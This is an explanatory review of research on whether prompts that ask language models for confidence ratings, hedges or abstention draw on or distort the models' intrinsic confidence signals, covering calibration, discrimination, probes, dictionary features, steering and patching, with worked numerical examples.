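# Do Prompts That Ask Language Models for Uncertainty Use or Degrade Their Intrinsic Confidence?

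## What are intrinsic and stated confidence, and what counts as a prompt for uncertainty?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text one fragment at a time and assign a probability to every fragment that could come next. These probabilities, and the internal computation that produces them, carry some information about whether an answer is right. Intrinsic confidence is this information, measured without asking the model how sure it is. Stated confidence is what the model writes when a prompt does ask, whether as a number, a category such as "almost certain" or a hedge such as "probably". Most users see only the model's text, so the usefulness of stated confidence depends a good deal on how it relates to intrinsic confidence.

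*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of asking a model for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The right answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but with identical instructions a model may give that answer on one run and the wrong "KRAS G12D" on the next. A prompt can ask for only the answer, for the answer followed by the probability that it is right, or for an answer with hedges wherever the model is unsure. The replies might be "KRAS G12C", "KRAS G12C, 90%" and "It is probably KRAS G12C".

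Do the "90%" and "probably" in these replies come from the same internal features that indicate, in the bare run, whether the answer is likely to be right? And does the request make those features, or the answer probabilities, a worse guide to correctness? Answering one question does not settle the other. The model could base its stated confidence on the intrinsic signal, whether or not the request distorts that signal, or it could use something else while the intrinsic signal stays as good as it was.

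### Tokens, layers and features

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, at each token position. Each layer in a stack reads this vector and adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix (the unembedding) converts the vector at the newest position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The model then draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

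A model's activations are the numbers inside it during a run. A feature is a direction in activation space, or a unit of a learned dictionary, that responds to an identifiable property of the text. One such dictionary is a transcoder, a sparse substitute for a model's feed-forward layer whose units people can read as features. Researchers look for features with probes, which are simple models that predict a property from activations. They test what a feature causes by steering (adding its direction to the activations) or patching (swapping in activations from another run).

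In these models, each token position receives information from earlier positions but not from later ones. Because of this restriction, called causal attention, it matters a great deal where in a prompt the request for confidence appears.

### Four measures of intrinsic confidence

The simplest measure of intrinsic confidence is the probability of the answer's own tokens. Suppose the model assigns 0.9 to "KRAS", 0.95 to "G12" and 0.55 to the final "C". The product is 0.47, but products shrink as answers get longer, so *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, here 0.78. However, the mean partly masks the low probability of the final "C", the only part of the answer in question. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each option is a single letter, so the letters' probabilities can be compared directly.

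When a model answers freely, a low token probability can also mean that it has several ways to phrase one answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are both right and split the probability between them.

Measuring agreement between samples avoids this problem. Researchers ask the model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in token choice, and count how often the answers match. They compare longer answers sentence by sentence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), a study of hedging words, uses a second model to judge whether each resampled response supports a given sentence, and scores inconsistency as 0 for yes, 1 for no and 0.5 where the judgment does not apply.

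Semantic entropy, a refinement by Farquhar and colleagues, groups sampled answers that mean the same thing, judged by whether each entails the other. It then computes the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p(c) log p(c), where p(c) is the probability of meaning c. Suppose six of ten samples name G12C, in three phrasings used twice each, and four name G12D in identical words. The entropy is 1.33 (with natural logarithms) if every phrasing counts as a separate answer, and 0.67 if the answers are grouped by meaning. Semantic entropy would be zero if all ten samples meant the same thing.

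To build a probe for correctness, researchers collect activations from many questions, label each answer right or wrong, and fit a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that turns activations into a probability of being right. The estimate depends on where in the text the activations are taken. Kadavath and colleagues trained a classifier on the question alone to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know". Other probes use activations from the end of the answer. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared the two designs across 11 models. The question-only probe necessarily gave the same score whichever answer the model produced, while the probe at the end of the answer responded to changes in the answer's meaning.

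These measures disagree because of how they are built. A model that has learned a common misconception will repeat it on every run, so agreement is perfect and semantic entropy is zero even though the answer is wrong. Only a measure trained on correctness labels might catch the error. Semantic entropy can also report uncertainty about a correct answer, as when Farquhar and colleagues' method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different meanings in answers about a broadcaster's launch date. Probes may pick up surface features of a question instead of anything the model computes about its answer. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, trained probes on five Qwen2.5 models to predict whether sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, at the earliest layer where a probe passed their threshold,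 it did no better in 9 of 11 cases than a classifier that saw only the words of the question.

How much the measures differ depends on the task. Farquhar and colleagues scored how well several of them separated wrong answers from right ones (AUROC, defined below). Averaged over 30 combinations of tasks and models, semantic entropy scored 0.790, entropy over exact token sequences 0.691, and a classifier on the model's final hidden state 0.687. That ranking may not hold in other settings, and the classifier was fairly basic. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reasonably conclude that answer probabilities are a proxy for uncertainty with its own errors. None of the four measures is the model's "true" confidence, and a prompt that weakens one may not affect the others.

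### Calibration and discrimination

Two properties make a confidence score useful, and a score can have either without the other. Calibration is agreement between the confidence and the share of answers that are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define it as perfect when, among all predictions with confidence p, a fraction p is correct, for every p: of 100 predictions at 0.8, 80 should be right. To estimate the shortfall from limited data they sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error,

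ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and n the total. Discrimination is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

Suppose a model gives ten answers with a confidence of 0.9 and ten with 0.6, and six in each group are right. The first bin is off by 0.3 and the second by 0, so the ECE is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0 = 0.15. The 12 right and 8 wrong answers form 96 right-wrong pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 24 pairs and the lower in 24, and the other 48 are ties. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (24 + 24) / 96 = 0.5. The confidence scores are only moderately miscalibrated, but they are useless for deciding which answers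 to trust.

If the twenty confidence scores stay the same but nine of the answers at 0.9 and three of those at 0.6 are right, the ECE is still 0.15, because the 0.6 bin is now off by 0.3. The AUROC rises to 0.81. A model that gave 0.6 to all twenty answers would have an ECE of zero, better than in either case, but it would not discriminate at all between right and wrong answers.

Real data show the same split. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, Xia and colleagues found that the probability of the answer's tokens had an ECE of 0.39 and an AUROC of 0.84, while a score computed from the model's attention heads had an ECE of 0.05 and an AUROC of 0.61. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar split on the 842 questions for which they had all their measures. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than agreement between samples (0.037 against 0.070), but only half its resolution, which measures how well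 scores separate right answers from wrong ones. After rescaling, the stated scores clustered near the overall share of right answers, 28 per cent. A claim that a prompt "improves calibration" should therefore be accompanied by a measure of discrimination.

Testing whether stated confidence follows intrinsic confidence requires a correlation between the two across questions, since neither ECE nor AUROC measures this. The result depends on the level at which the correlation is computed. Zhang and colleagues tested 30 models with a prompt that asked for an answer and a rating from 0 to 10. When they averaged both kinds of confidence within each combination of model, task and prompt, the averages correlated at 0.48. Across individual questions within a combination, the mean correlation was 0.135. Ghosh and colleagues report a pooled correlation of 0.086 between raw stated confidence and their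 probe. It rose to 0.83 after they calibrated the scores separately for each model and task, mostly because some tasks are harder than others. A high correlation of this sort shows that both scores fall on hard tasks, but it is little evidence of whether "90%" on the sotorasib question reflects the model's state on that question.

### Kinds of uncertainty prompts

An uncertainty prompt is any prompt that asks for a confidence rating, for hedging, or for abstention when unsure. A rating is a judgment about an answer, given as a number or a label from a list, while a hedge changes the answer's wording and abstention replaces the answer. Whether to abstain depends on the consequences of answering or abstaining as well as on confidence. The timing of the request also matters. It can come before any answer exists, ask for the answer and the expression of doubt in one response, or follow a finished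 answer.

| | Before an answer exists | In the same response | After a finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How likely are you to get this right?" | "Give your best guess and its probability" (a joint prompt) | "How likely is this answer to be right?" |
| Hedge | Not applicable: a hedge needs an answer to qualify | "Answer, and mark what you are unsure of" | "Rewrite this answer with suitable hedges" |
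| Abstention | "Would you attempt this question?" | "Answer, or pass if unsure" | "Keep or withdraw this answer" |

Different ways of asking a model for its confidence may not measure the same quantity. Ghosh and colleagues asked for confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and as a choice between answering and passing. Before the experiment, they decided to treat the formats as equivalent only if their rank correlation was at least 0.60. Numbers and labels correlated at 0.13, labels and passing at 0.25, and numbers and passing at −0.07. The correlations were low partly because 13,121 of 15,000 numerical ratings were 90 or higher, which left little variation. But the ratings also conflicted with the choices. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two and a pass scored zero, so answering has a better expected score than passing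 only when the chance of being right exceeds two thirds. Yet the model passed in 26.8 per cent of the cases with a rating of 90 or more. All five models came from one family and had at most 7 billion parameters, so the degree of inconsistency may differ in larger models.

One common method, P(True), has features of both intrinsic and stated confidence. Kadavath and colleagues show a model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of the token "True". This score is a token probability, but the model computes it in response to a question about the answer, so P(True) belongs with the post-answer requests. P(IK) counts as an intrinsic measure because it involves no such question.

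Information in these models flows only forward, so a request for confidence can affect only the tokens that come after it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) used a post-answer request, in which the prompt gave a question and the model's earlier answer, then asked for a confidence category. The activations at the answer, and at the line break after it, are therefore the same as when the model first wrote the answer. The request cannot damage the intrinsic signal at those positions, though the model's stated confidence may reflect that signal well, badly or not at all. A joint prompt puts the request before the answer, where it can affect every token that follows, including which answer the model gives.

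### Three meanings of "degrade"

The claim that uncertainty prompts degrade intrinsic confidence can mean that the answer probabilities become less calibrated, or worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Testing this requires comparing the probabilities with and without the request, but a prompt that changes the answers also changes the accuracy against which ECE measures those probabilities. Kim and Kang avoided this by holding each answer fixed and changing only the text before it. The same answers had a mean token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after a joint prompt that asked for a best guess and a probability. An instruction to give only a short guess, with no mention of confidence, produced most of the change in how the token score ranked right and wrong answers, so a bare question is a poor baseline for judging what the request for confidence does. Some researchers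 avoid the problem by measuring confidence where no request is present. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a study of abstention, takes its main confidence measure from a phase in which the model must choose one of four options and cannot decline, and describes that measure as "uncontaminated" by the abstention decision.

"Degrade" could also mean that correctness becomes harder to recover from the activations. For example, a probe might separate right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.80 when the model only answers, but 0.70 when it answers under a joint prompt. This could happen even if the answer probabilities stayed the same, because a probe can use information that never reaches the output. How to interpret the drop depends on whether the researchers fitted a new probe for the joint prompt. If the old probe does worse but a new one recovers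 the 0.80, the information is still in the activations, but in a different direction.

People also speak of degradation when stated confidence departs from an intrinsic signal that has not changed. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) compared how assertive a model's explanations sound with its internal certainty about political statements. The two were only weakly related, and explanations remained highly assertive where internal certainty was low. Numerical ratings can also be far from the intrinsic signal. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above average token probability for the same questions on a ten-option multiple-choice test. For one of the models, Gemma-3-4B, which answered 16 per cent of the questions correctly, the ECE was 0.78 for stated confidence and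 0.50 for token probability, so both measures were poor and the stated one was worse. Such a gap is a failure of reporting, and the request may have left the intrinsic signal unchanged. Only a comparison with a run that lacks the request can show whether the signal itself has suffered.

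## How can one tell whether two prompts engage the same internal features?

Adding a request for confidence to a prompt makes the text longer, introduces new words, and may change the model's answer or its format. To isolate the request's effect on intrinsic confidence, researchers therefore build prompts that differ as little as possible and compare the resulting activations using several measures. Most of these measures detect whether two prompts make the same information available, but testing whether the model uses that information requires an intervention.

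### Matched prompts

To compare prompts, researchers first have the model answer questions with known answers under a plain prompt, then store each answer and mark it right or wrong. They place the stored answer in every version of the prompt. One version contains no request, another asks for a confidence rating, and a useful third asks for something unrelated in about as many words, such as the number of letters in the answer. As the model processes each version, the researchers record the residual stream at the same layer and the matching token.

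As in Kim and Kang's experiment, the stored answers keep accuracy the same under every prompt. However, the model might have written a different answer if the prompt asked for its uncertainty, so its activations on the stored answer may be unusual. Researchers can avoid this by keeping only the questions that get the same answer under both prompts, but those are likely to be the easier ones.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) studies reasoning with a closely matched pair of prompts. Both contain the same user message, but their system instructions, which set how the model should respond, differ. One asks for step-by-step reasoning and the other for the answer alone. Even in this pair, the instructions also differ slightly in how they describe the answer's format.

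Where researchers read the activations depends on where the request appears. When the request follows the answer, only the tokens from the request onwards are worth comparing. With a joint prompt, the last token of the answer is a natural choice. Another common choice is the last token of the whole prompt, from which the model begins its reply. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), which studies whether models register that someone is testing them, uses this position for its main analyses and also averages over all prompt tokens for one model. That average is less suitable for uncertainty prompts because it mixes the tokens of the question with those of the request.

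### A rise in activation can keep or destroy information

The simplest measure is the difference of means. For N questions it is

v = (1/N) Σ [h(question, request) − h(question, no request)],

where h is the activation vector at the chosen layer and position. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give a formula of the same form for pairs of prompts that differ in one behaviour. The vector v contains everything that the request changes on average, including the effects of its wording and of the expected format. It does not depend on which answers are right, so it cannot show what happened to the information about correctness.

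Suppose a feature responds to uncertainty. Under the plain prompt it averages 4 on wrong answers and 2 on right ones, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2 in each group. The chance that a random wrong answer has a higher activation than a random right one is

AUROC = Φ((4 − 2) / (2√2)) = Φ(0.71) ≈ 0.76,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now compare two requests for confidence, prompt A and prompt B, that leave the standard deviation at 2. Half of the answers are right.

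| | Plain prompt | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean on wrong answers | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Mean on right answers | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Mean over all answers | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| AUROC | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

The difference of means is 3 for both prompts, so a researcher who reported only that each request "activates the uncertainty feature" would miss that prompt A keeps all of the information about correctness and prompt B removes it from this feature. One can detect the loss by subtracting the gap between wrong and right answers under the plain prompt from the gap under the request, which gives 0 for prompt A and −2 for prompt B. The spread also matters, since a prompt that kept the gap of 2 but doubled the standard deviation to 4 would lower the AUROC to 0.64.

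Prompt A can still distort probabilities calculated from the activation. Under the plain prompt, the log-odds that an answer is wrong are 0.5 × (activation − 3). Under prompt A, they are 0.5 × (activation − 6). Applying the plain-prompt formula under prompt A gives an answer with activation 6 an 82 per cent chance of being wrong, when the actual chance is 50 per cent. Calibration is much worse, although discrimination is unchanged. Subtracting 3 from the activation before applying the plain-prompt formula corrects the calibration.

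Stated confidence can shift in a similar way. *DirEAG* (2026), a method for calibrating stated confidence in mathematical reasoning, collects ratings under five prompts that range from cautious to highly confident. It uses a separate offset for each prompt and the same slope for all five, which corrects the scale without changing the order of the ratings within a prompt. This works if the prompts behave like prompt A, but an offset can't restore the information lost under prompt B.

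### Probes and transfer

One feature may not hold all the information, so researchers usually train a probe on the whole activation vector. A linear probe estimates the probability that an answer is right as

p = sigmoid(w · h + b),

where w is a vector of weights, b is an offset, and h has usually been rescaled so that each dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label need not be a simple right or wrong. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a prompt that asks only for an answer, and trains a ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps the weights small) to predict the share of repeated samples in which the model answers the question correctly.

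Researchers must test a probe on questions that were not in its training data. With matched prompts, all versions of a question must go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the probe could link a test question to the label it had in training. Mehrafarin and Konstas split their data by question for a similar reason, since activations from the same chain of reasoning closely resemble each other.

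Training a separate probe for each prompt shows how much linearly decodable information each one offers. If the AUROC is 0.80 under both, asking for uncertainty has not reduced that information. But the information may still differ, because two signals can have the same AUROC while ranking different questions correctly. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model's activations had an AUROC of 0.756 and a calibration error of 0.044, while the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.758 and a calibration error of 0.093. One cannot tell from these figures whether the two erred on the same forecasts.

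Transfer is a stricter test. The researcher trains a probe under the plain prompt, keeps its weights fixed, and applies it to activations recorded under the request. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes this procedure for pairs of models, and it works equally well for pairs of prompts. The original rescaling must also stay fixed, because recomputing the averages would erase a shift like that of prompt A before it could be measured. A new probe trained on the target data gives the highest score to expect from the transferred probe. The transferred probe's score depends only on the component of the activation along w, so a request can change most of the activation vector without affecting the score if the change is perpendicular to w.

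When a probe trained on one prompt is tested on another, beating chance is a weak standard, so a comparison should report the probe's score on its original prompt next to the transferred score. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning would lead the model to the right answer when moved into a run without reasoning. They then applied each task's probe to the other 24 tasks. For Meta's LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probes did better than chance in 587 of 600 task pairs, but their average AUROC was 0.66, compared with 0.84 on the tasks they were trained on.

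If a probe trained on one prompt fails on another, but a new probe trained on the second prompt succeeds, the signal may still lie in the same direction. The noise around it may have changed, so that the first probe's weights no longer cancel it.

Successful transfer can also be misleading. Matched prompts contain the same questions, so a probe that responds only to a question's subject will transfer perfectly. A good check is whether the transferred probe still ranks a right and a wrong answer to the same question correctly when the model is given each.

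### Angles between directions

Researchers often summarise the comparison of two probes in one number, the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

cos θ = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖).

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. With 4,096 dimensions, their cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore very unlikely to arise by chance, even though the two vectors are 84 degrees apart.

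The upper end of the scale also needs a reference, because two probes trained on the same prompt do not have a cosine of 1. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time, and compared the two least similar versions. The median cosine was 0.82 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.84 for Qwen 2.5 7B, even though any two versions shared three quarters of their training questions. A cosine of 0.8 between probes from different prompts may therefore not reflect any difference between the prompts.

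A cosine near 0 is harder to interpret than it seems. Take two activations,

h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n,

where s is the intrinsic signal and n is unrelated noise. They are independent, with variances of 4 and 0.25. The best probe for s subtracts the second activation from the first, which removes the noise completely, so its weights are (1, −1). Suppose that the model's stated confidence follows h₁ + h₂, with weights (1, 1). The cosine between the two weight vectors is

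(1 × 1 + (−1) × 1) / (√2 × √2) = 0.

But h₁ + h₂ equals s + 2n. Its covariance with s is 4 and its variance is 4 + 4 × 0.25 = 5, so its correlation with s is 4/√(4 × 5), or about 0.89. The stated confidence therefore closely tracks the intrinsic signal, even though its weights are exactly perpendicular to the probe's.

The example follows one by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, where one channel of a brain recording contains a signal plus the heartbeat and another contains the heartbeat alone. The best classifier gives both channels equally strong weights, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the signal is present in both. Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which extract a signal, from its pattern, which shows where in the data the signal appears. For a single score the pattern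 is proportional to

a = Σₕ w,

where Σₕ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This is the same as the covariance of each activation with the score. In the example the pattern of the probe is (4, 0) and that of the stated confidence is (4.5, 0.5). Their cosine is 0.99. Weights and patterns coincide only under special conditions, such as uncorrelated activations with equal variances, which a language model's activations are unlikely to meet.

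The pattern and the weight vector differ greatly in practice. Across 150 probes, Mehrafarin and Konstas found that the pattern had a median cosine of 0.99 with the simple difference between class means. The weight vector had a median cosine with the pattern of only 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. This does not make the weights wrong. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) explains that a trained classifier can find a direction that separates two classes better than the line between their means. The weights also depend on the training settings. In ridge regression, for example, a stronger penalty on large weights moves the weight vector closer to the pattern, so two teams could obtain different cosines from the same activations.

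*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap* describes the directions for accuracy and stated confidence as nearly orthogonal, but that alone doesn't show whether the two signals are related. Patterns can make unrelated signals look similar if the activations vary much more along one direction than along the others, because almost any weight vector then yields a pattern close to that direction. Probes trained on shuffled labels provide a suitable baseline. It also helps to measure the relationship directly by correlating the two probes' scores on new questions, which gives 0.89 in the example.

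When a signal occupies several directions, researchers can compare whole subspaces by their principal angles. Let the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. The singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂ are the cosines of the principal angles, from the smallest angle to the largest. Chance matters more than it does for single directions, because large subspaces contain some directions that are close to each other even if the subspaces are random. In 4,096 dimensions, the smallest angle between two random subspaces is about 85 degrees if each has 10 dimensions and about 72 degrees if each has 100. A measured angle of 72 degrees would therefore be clear evidence of overlap between 10-dimensional subspaces, but no evidence of overlap between 100-dimensional ones. The problem of perpendicular weights also applies to principal angles between subspaces of probe weights.

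### Overlap of dictionary features and circuit components

A learned dictionary offers a comparison in terms of features that people can often name. The commonest kind is the sparse autoencoder, which resembles a transcoder but reconstructs the activations it receives instead of predicting a layer's output. An encoder turns the activation x into a long list of mostly zero feature activations, z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and a decoder rebuilds x as W_dec z + b_dec. Researchers list the features that are active under each prompt, or those whose removal changes the output, and compute the overlap

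J = |F₁ ∩ F₂| / |F₁ ∪ F₂|,

the number of shared features divided by the number in either set. They can do the same for circuit components, such as the attention heads and feed-forward layers that a behaviour depends on.

The overlap between two uncertainty prompts is informative only if it exceeds the overlap of each with an unrelated request, because some features and components are active for almost any text or are necessary for any fluent reply. Random choice is too weak a baseline, since two random sets of 50 features from a dictionary of 65,536 would share 0.04 features on average, and nearly any real pair of prompts would share more.

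J also depends on the sizes of the two sets. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) selected features of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, for several tasks. With one type of dictionary, they identified 5 features for copying a sequence and 78 for completing a rule. Even if the larger set had contained all 5 copying features, J would have been only 0.06. The counts also depended on the type of dictionary. Two other types, trained on the same layer with the same number of features, gave 22 and 20 features for the rule task.

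Passing the difference vector v through the encoder is an unreliable way to find out which features a request adds. Mayne and colleagues tried this with a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and four of the five most active features were the same as for a vector of zeros. This happened because the difference vector was so short that the encoder's built-in offsets dominated the result. An encoder of this type also cannot output negative values, so it misses features that a prompt suppresses. In their data, 51.2 per cent of the features active on either kind of prompt were more active on the prompts that lacked the behaviour. They propose decomposing the activations of each prompt separately and then subtracting, although this doubles the number of reconstruction errors.

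Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) point out in *Steering LLMs?* that dictionaries are also incomplete. A signal may be absent from the list of features but present in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Finding no overlap is therefore weaker evidence than finding substantial overlap, and a probe trained on the reconstruction error can show whether information about correctness remains there. Jørgensen and Hansen also apply the argument about weights and patterns to dictionaries, taking a feature's direction from the decoder because the encoder's weights may partly serve to cancel noise.

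### Other differences between the prompts

The words in a prompt can activate features even if the model doesn't assess its answer. A prompt that contains "uncertain" will probably activate a feature for that word, whether the question is easy or hard. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which respond to particular text, from output features, which promote particular words in the reply. One feature in Gemma 2 responded strongly to the word "primary". Increasing it to high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary", rather than write about primary things. In the two models they tested, input features were typical of the first half of the layers and output features of the last third.

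Researchers can test whether a feature responds to the word "uncertain" or to the request for a judgment by varying the two separately. Some prompts should mention uncertainty without asking for a judgment, such as by asking how many letters "uncertain" has. Others should ask for a judgment without using the word, such as by asking for the chance that the answer is right. If the feature responded only to the word, its activation would rise by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, as it did with prompt A in the example. The difference in activation between right and wrong answers is therefore a better test than the average activation.

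Adding a request also shifts the position of later tokens, which a control request of equal length can account for. The problem is harder if position is related to correctness, for instance because the model writes more before it answers a hard question. A probe could then use position to estimate the answer's chance of being right. Mehrafarin and Konstas measured the possible effect by shuffling labels among activations at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. The control probes reached an average AUROC of 0.55 on LLaMA, while the real ones reached 0.84, so position explained little in that case.

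Small samples also create apparent relationships, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* repeats its correlations with a randomly chosen direction. It also builds each direction from 16 pairs of prompts that are not in the test data, so the direction is not fitted to the examples used to judge it.

Even with these controls, a probe may find information that the model never uses. A linear probe can also miss information that the model uses in a nonlinear way.

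### Steering, patching and swapping

Steering adds a direction d to the activation,

h′ = h + αd,

where α sets the strength. To test whether stated confidence depends on an intrinsic signal, a researcher can take the direction from right answers to wrong ones under the plain prompt, then add it while the model processes a request for confidence. If the model's rating relies on that signal, it should fall as α grows and rise when α is negative.

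The result of a steering experiment can depend on which direction is added. In the example with h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n, adding the probe's weights (1, −1) leaves h₁ + h₂ unchanged, so stated confidence would not move and a researcher might wrongly conclude that it ignores the intrinsic signal. Adding the pattern (1, 0) raises h₁ + h₂ by 1. A pattern or a difference of means is therefore safer for steering than probe weights.

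Steering a model strongly enough in any direction can change its output, so a direction's effect should be compared with the effects of random directions of the same size. *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (2026) compared a direction for ambiguity with 20 random ones. Steering generally had little effect on calibration, and the ambiguity direction beat most of the random directions only in some settings. The paper's training method, which adjusts the model within a subspace related to ambiguity, improved calibration more. But training with a random subspace of the same size also improved calibration, so only the ambiguity subspace's additional improvement over the random one is evidence for the role of ambiguity.

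Steering may also vary in its effects across contexts. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, measures consistency as the average cosine between the change in the logits in each context and the mean change over all contexts, and also counts how many other features change by more than a threshold. Both checks are useful for studying confidence because a lower confidence rating could be a side effect if the steering direction also changes the answer or disrupts the text.

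Researchers can remove a single dictionary feature or set it to a chosen value. Replacing the original activation with a reconstruction already changes the model's behavior somewhat, so Hoang and colleagues compare the output after removal with the output from the full reconstruction. Jørgensen and Hansen instead add the reconstruction error back after editing the feature. Hoang and colleagues found that removing the same feature in different contexts rarely shifted the logits in one consistent direction. Two prompts can therefore activate the same feature and still differ in how it affects the output.

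In their patching experiment, Mehrafarin and Konstas took activations from the run with step-by-step reasoning and inserted them, one at a time, at the end of the prompt that asked for a direct answer. On average, 17 per cent of these activations led LLaMA to the right answer, and 28 per cent led Qwen to it. These figures also need a baseline, because guessing could largely explain why Qwen's rate was 46 per cent on tasks with two possible answers and 22 per cent on the others. A complete activation vector may also contain the answer itself, along with anything else that differs between the two runs.

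The corresponding test for confidence swaps activations between trials. A researcher picks one question that the model rated "almost certain" and another that it rated "unlikely", then moves the activation at one position from one run to the other. If the rating changes towards that of the donor question, the activation at that position carries information that determines the rating. To test a particular direction, one can swap only the component along it:

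h′ = h + [(h_donor − h) · u] u,

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. Suppose u comes from the plain prompt and the swap takes place under the request. A change in the rating then shows that stated confidence depends on a direction that also carries the intrinsic signal. The rest of the output should stay the same. Hoang and colleagues use a test of this kind for facts, in which a swap should make the model place Paris in Japan without altering other facts about the city, such as its language. For confidence, a swap should change the rating but leave the answer alone.

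Patching can also help locate damage. If a joint prompt lowers the AUROC of the answer probabilities, researchers can insert activations from the plain prompt at the answer tokens and see whether the AUROC recovers. A recovery would show that the damage was in the replaced activations. If the AUROC doesn't recover, the result is harder to interpret, because later tokens still attend to the request, which can restore its effect. Similarly, if removing a feature that supports stated confidence leaves the rating unchanged, a second feature with similar information may be sustaining it.

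## Does a request for confidence read an existing state or start a new computation?

Because of causal attention, a request for confidence that follows an answer cannot change how the model produced that answer. Suppose a model answers the sotorasib question with "KRAS G12C", giving the final "C" a probability of 0.55, and the user then asks how sure it is. The probability of the "C" remains 0.55, and a probe on that token returns the same score. Measures of intrinsic confidence taken from the answer therefore have the same ECE and AUROC with or without the request.

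This argument requires the text before the answer to stay the same. Researchers often copy a finished answer into a new prompt, and the activations at the copied answer then depend on how that prompt begins. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in the same answers placed in the assistant's turn and in the user's turn. All the models were significantly more confident and worse calibrated when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The marker for whose turn it is comes before the answer, so it can influence the activations at the answer as well as the rating. The prompt that a token probability comes from also matters, and Kim and Kang record it for each study in their review of published comparisons.

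Requesting confidence before the answer can change the answer, and if the model must also give its rating first, it has no answer to assess. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared ratings given before and after answering on 1,800 samples in each of several domains. The later ratings were better calibrated and predicted correctness better in nearly all settings. The improvement was generally modest and largest in mathematics. Having an answer to assess evidently helps, but this comparison cannot show whether the model assesses the answer while writing it or only after the request arrives.

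### Computation on demand or retrieval

Kumaran and colleagues set out two hypotheses. Under just-in-time computation, the model does not specifically assess its confidence while it answers, and works out a rating from the question and answer only when asked for one. Under cached retrieval, the model assesses the answer as it produces it, stores the result in the activations next to the answer, and retrieves it when asked for a rating. Both are possible with causal attention, because neither requires the request to change earlier activations. They differ in which activations the rating depends on.

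The main experiments tested Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model with 62 layers, on factual questions from TriviaQA. The prompt gave a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by a new line. It then listed ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and asked the model to choose one without any reasoning. Each class began with a different token, so the researchers could read the rating from the model's next-token scores. Gemma had answered 77.4 per cent of the questions correctly. Its ratings had an ECE of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71, so they contained some information about whether its answers were correct.

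The test focuses on two positions in this prompt, the newline straight after the answer and the final colon. The instruction to rate has not yet appeared at the newline, and the model writes its rating from the colon. If the model stores a confidence assessment, changing the activation at the newline should change the rating, and this effect should appear in earlier layers than the effect of changing the activation at the colon. If the model computes confidence only on demand, the newline should hold no specific representation of confidence. The token after the newline served as a control.

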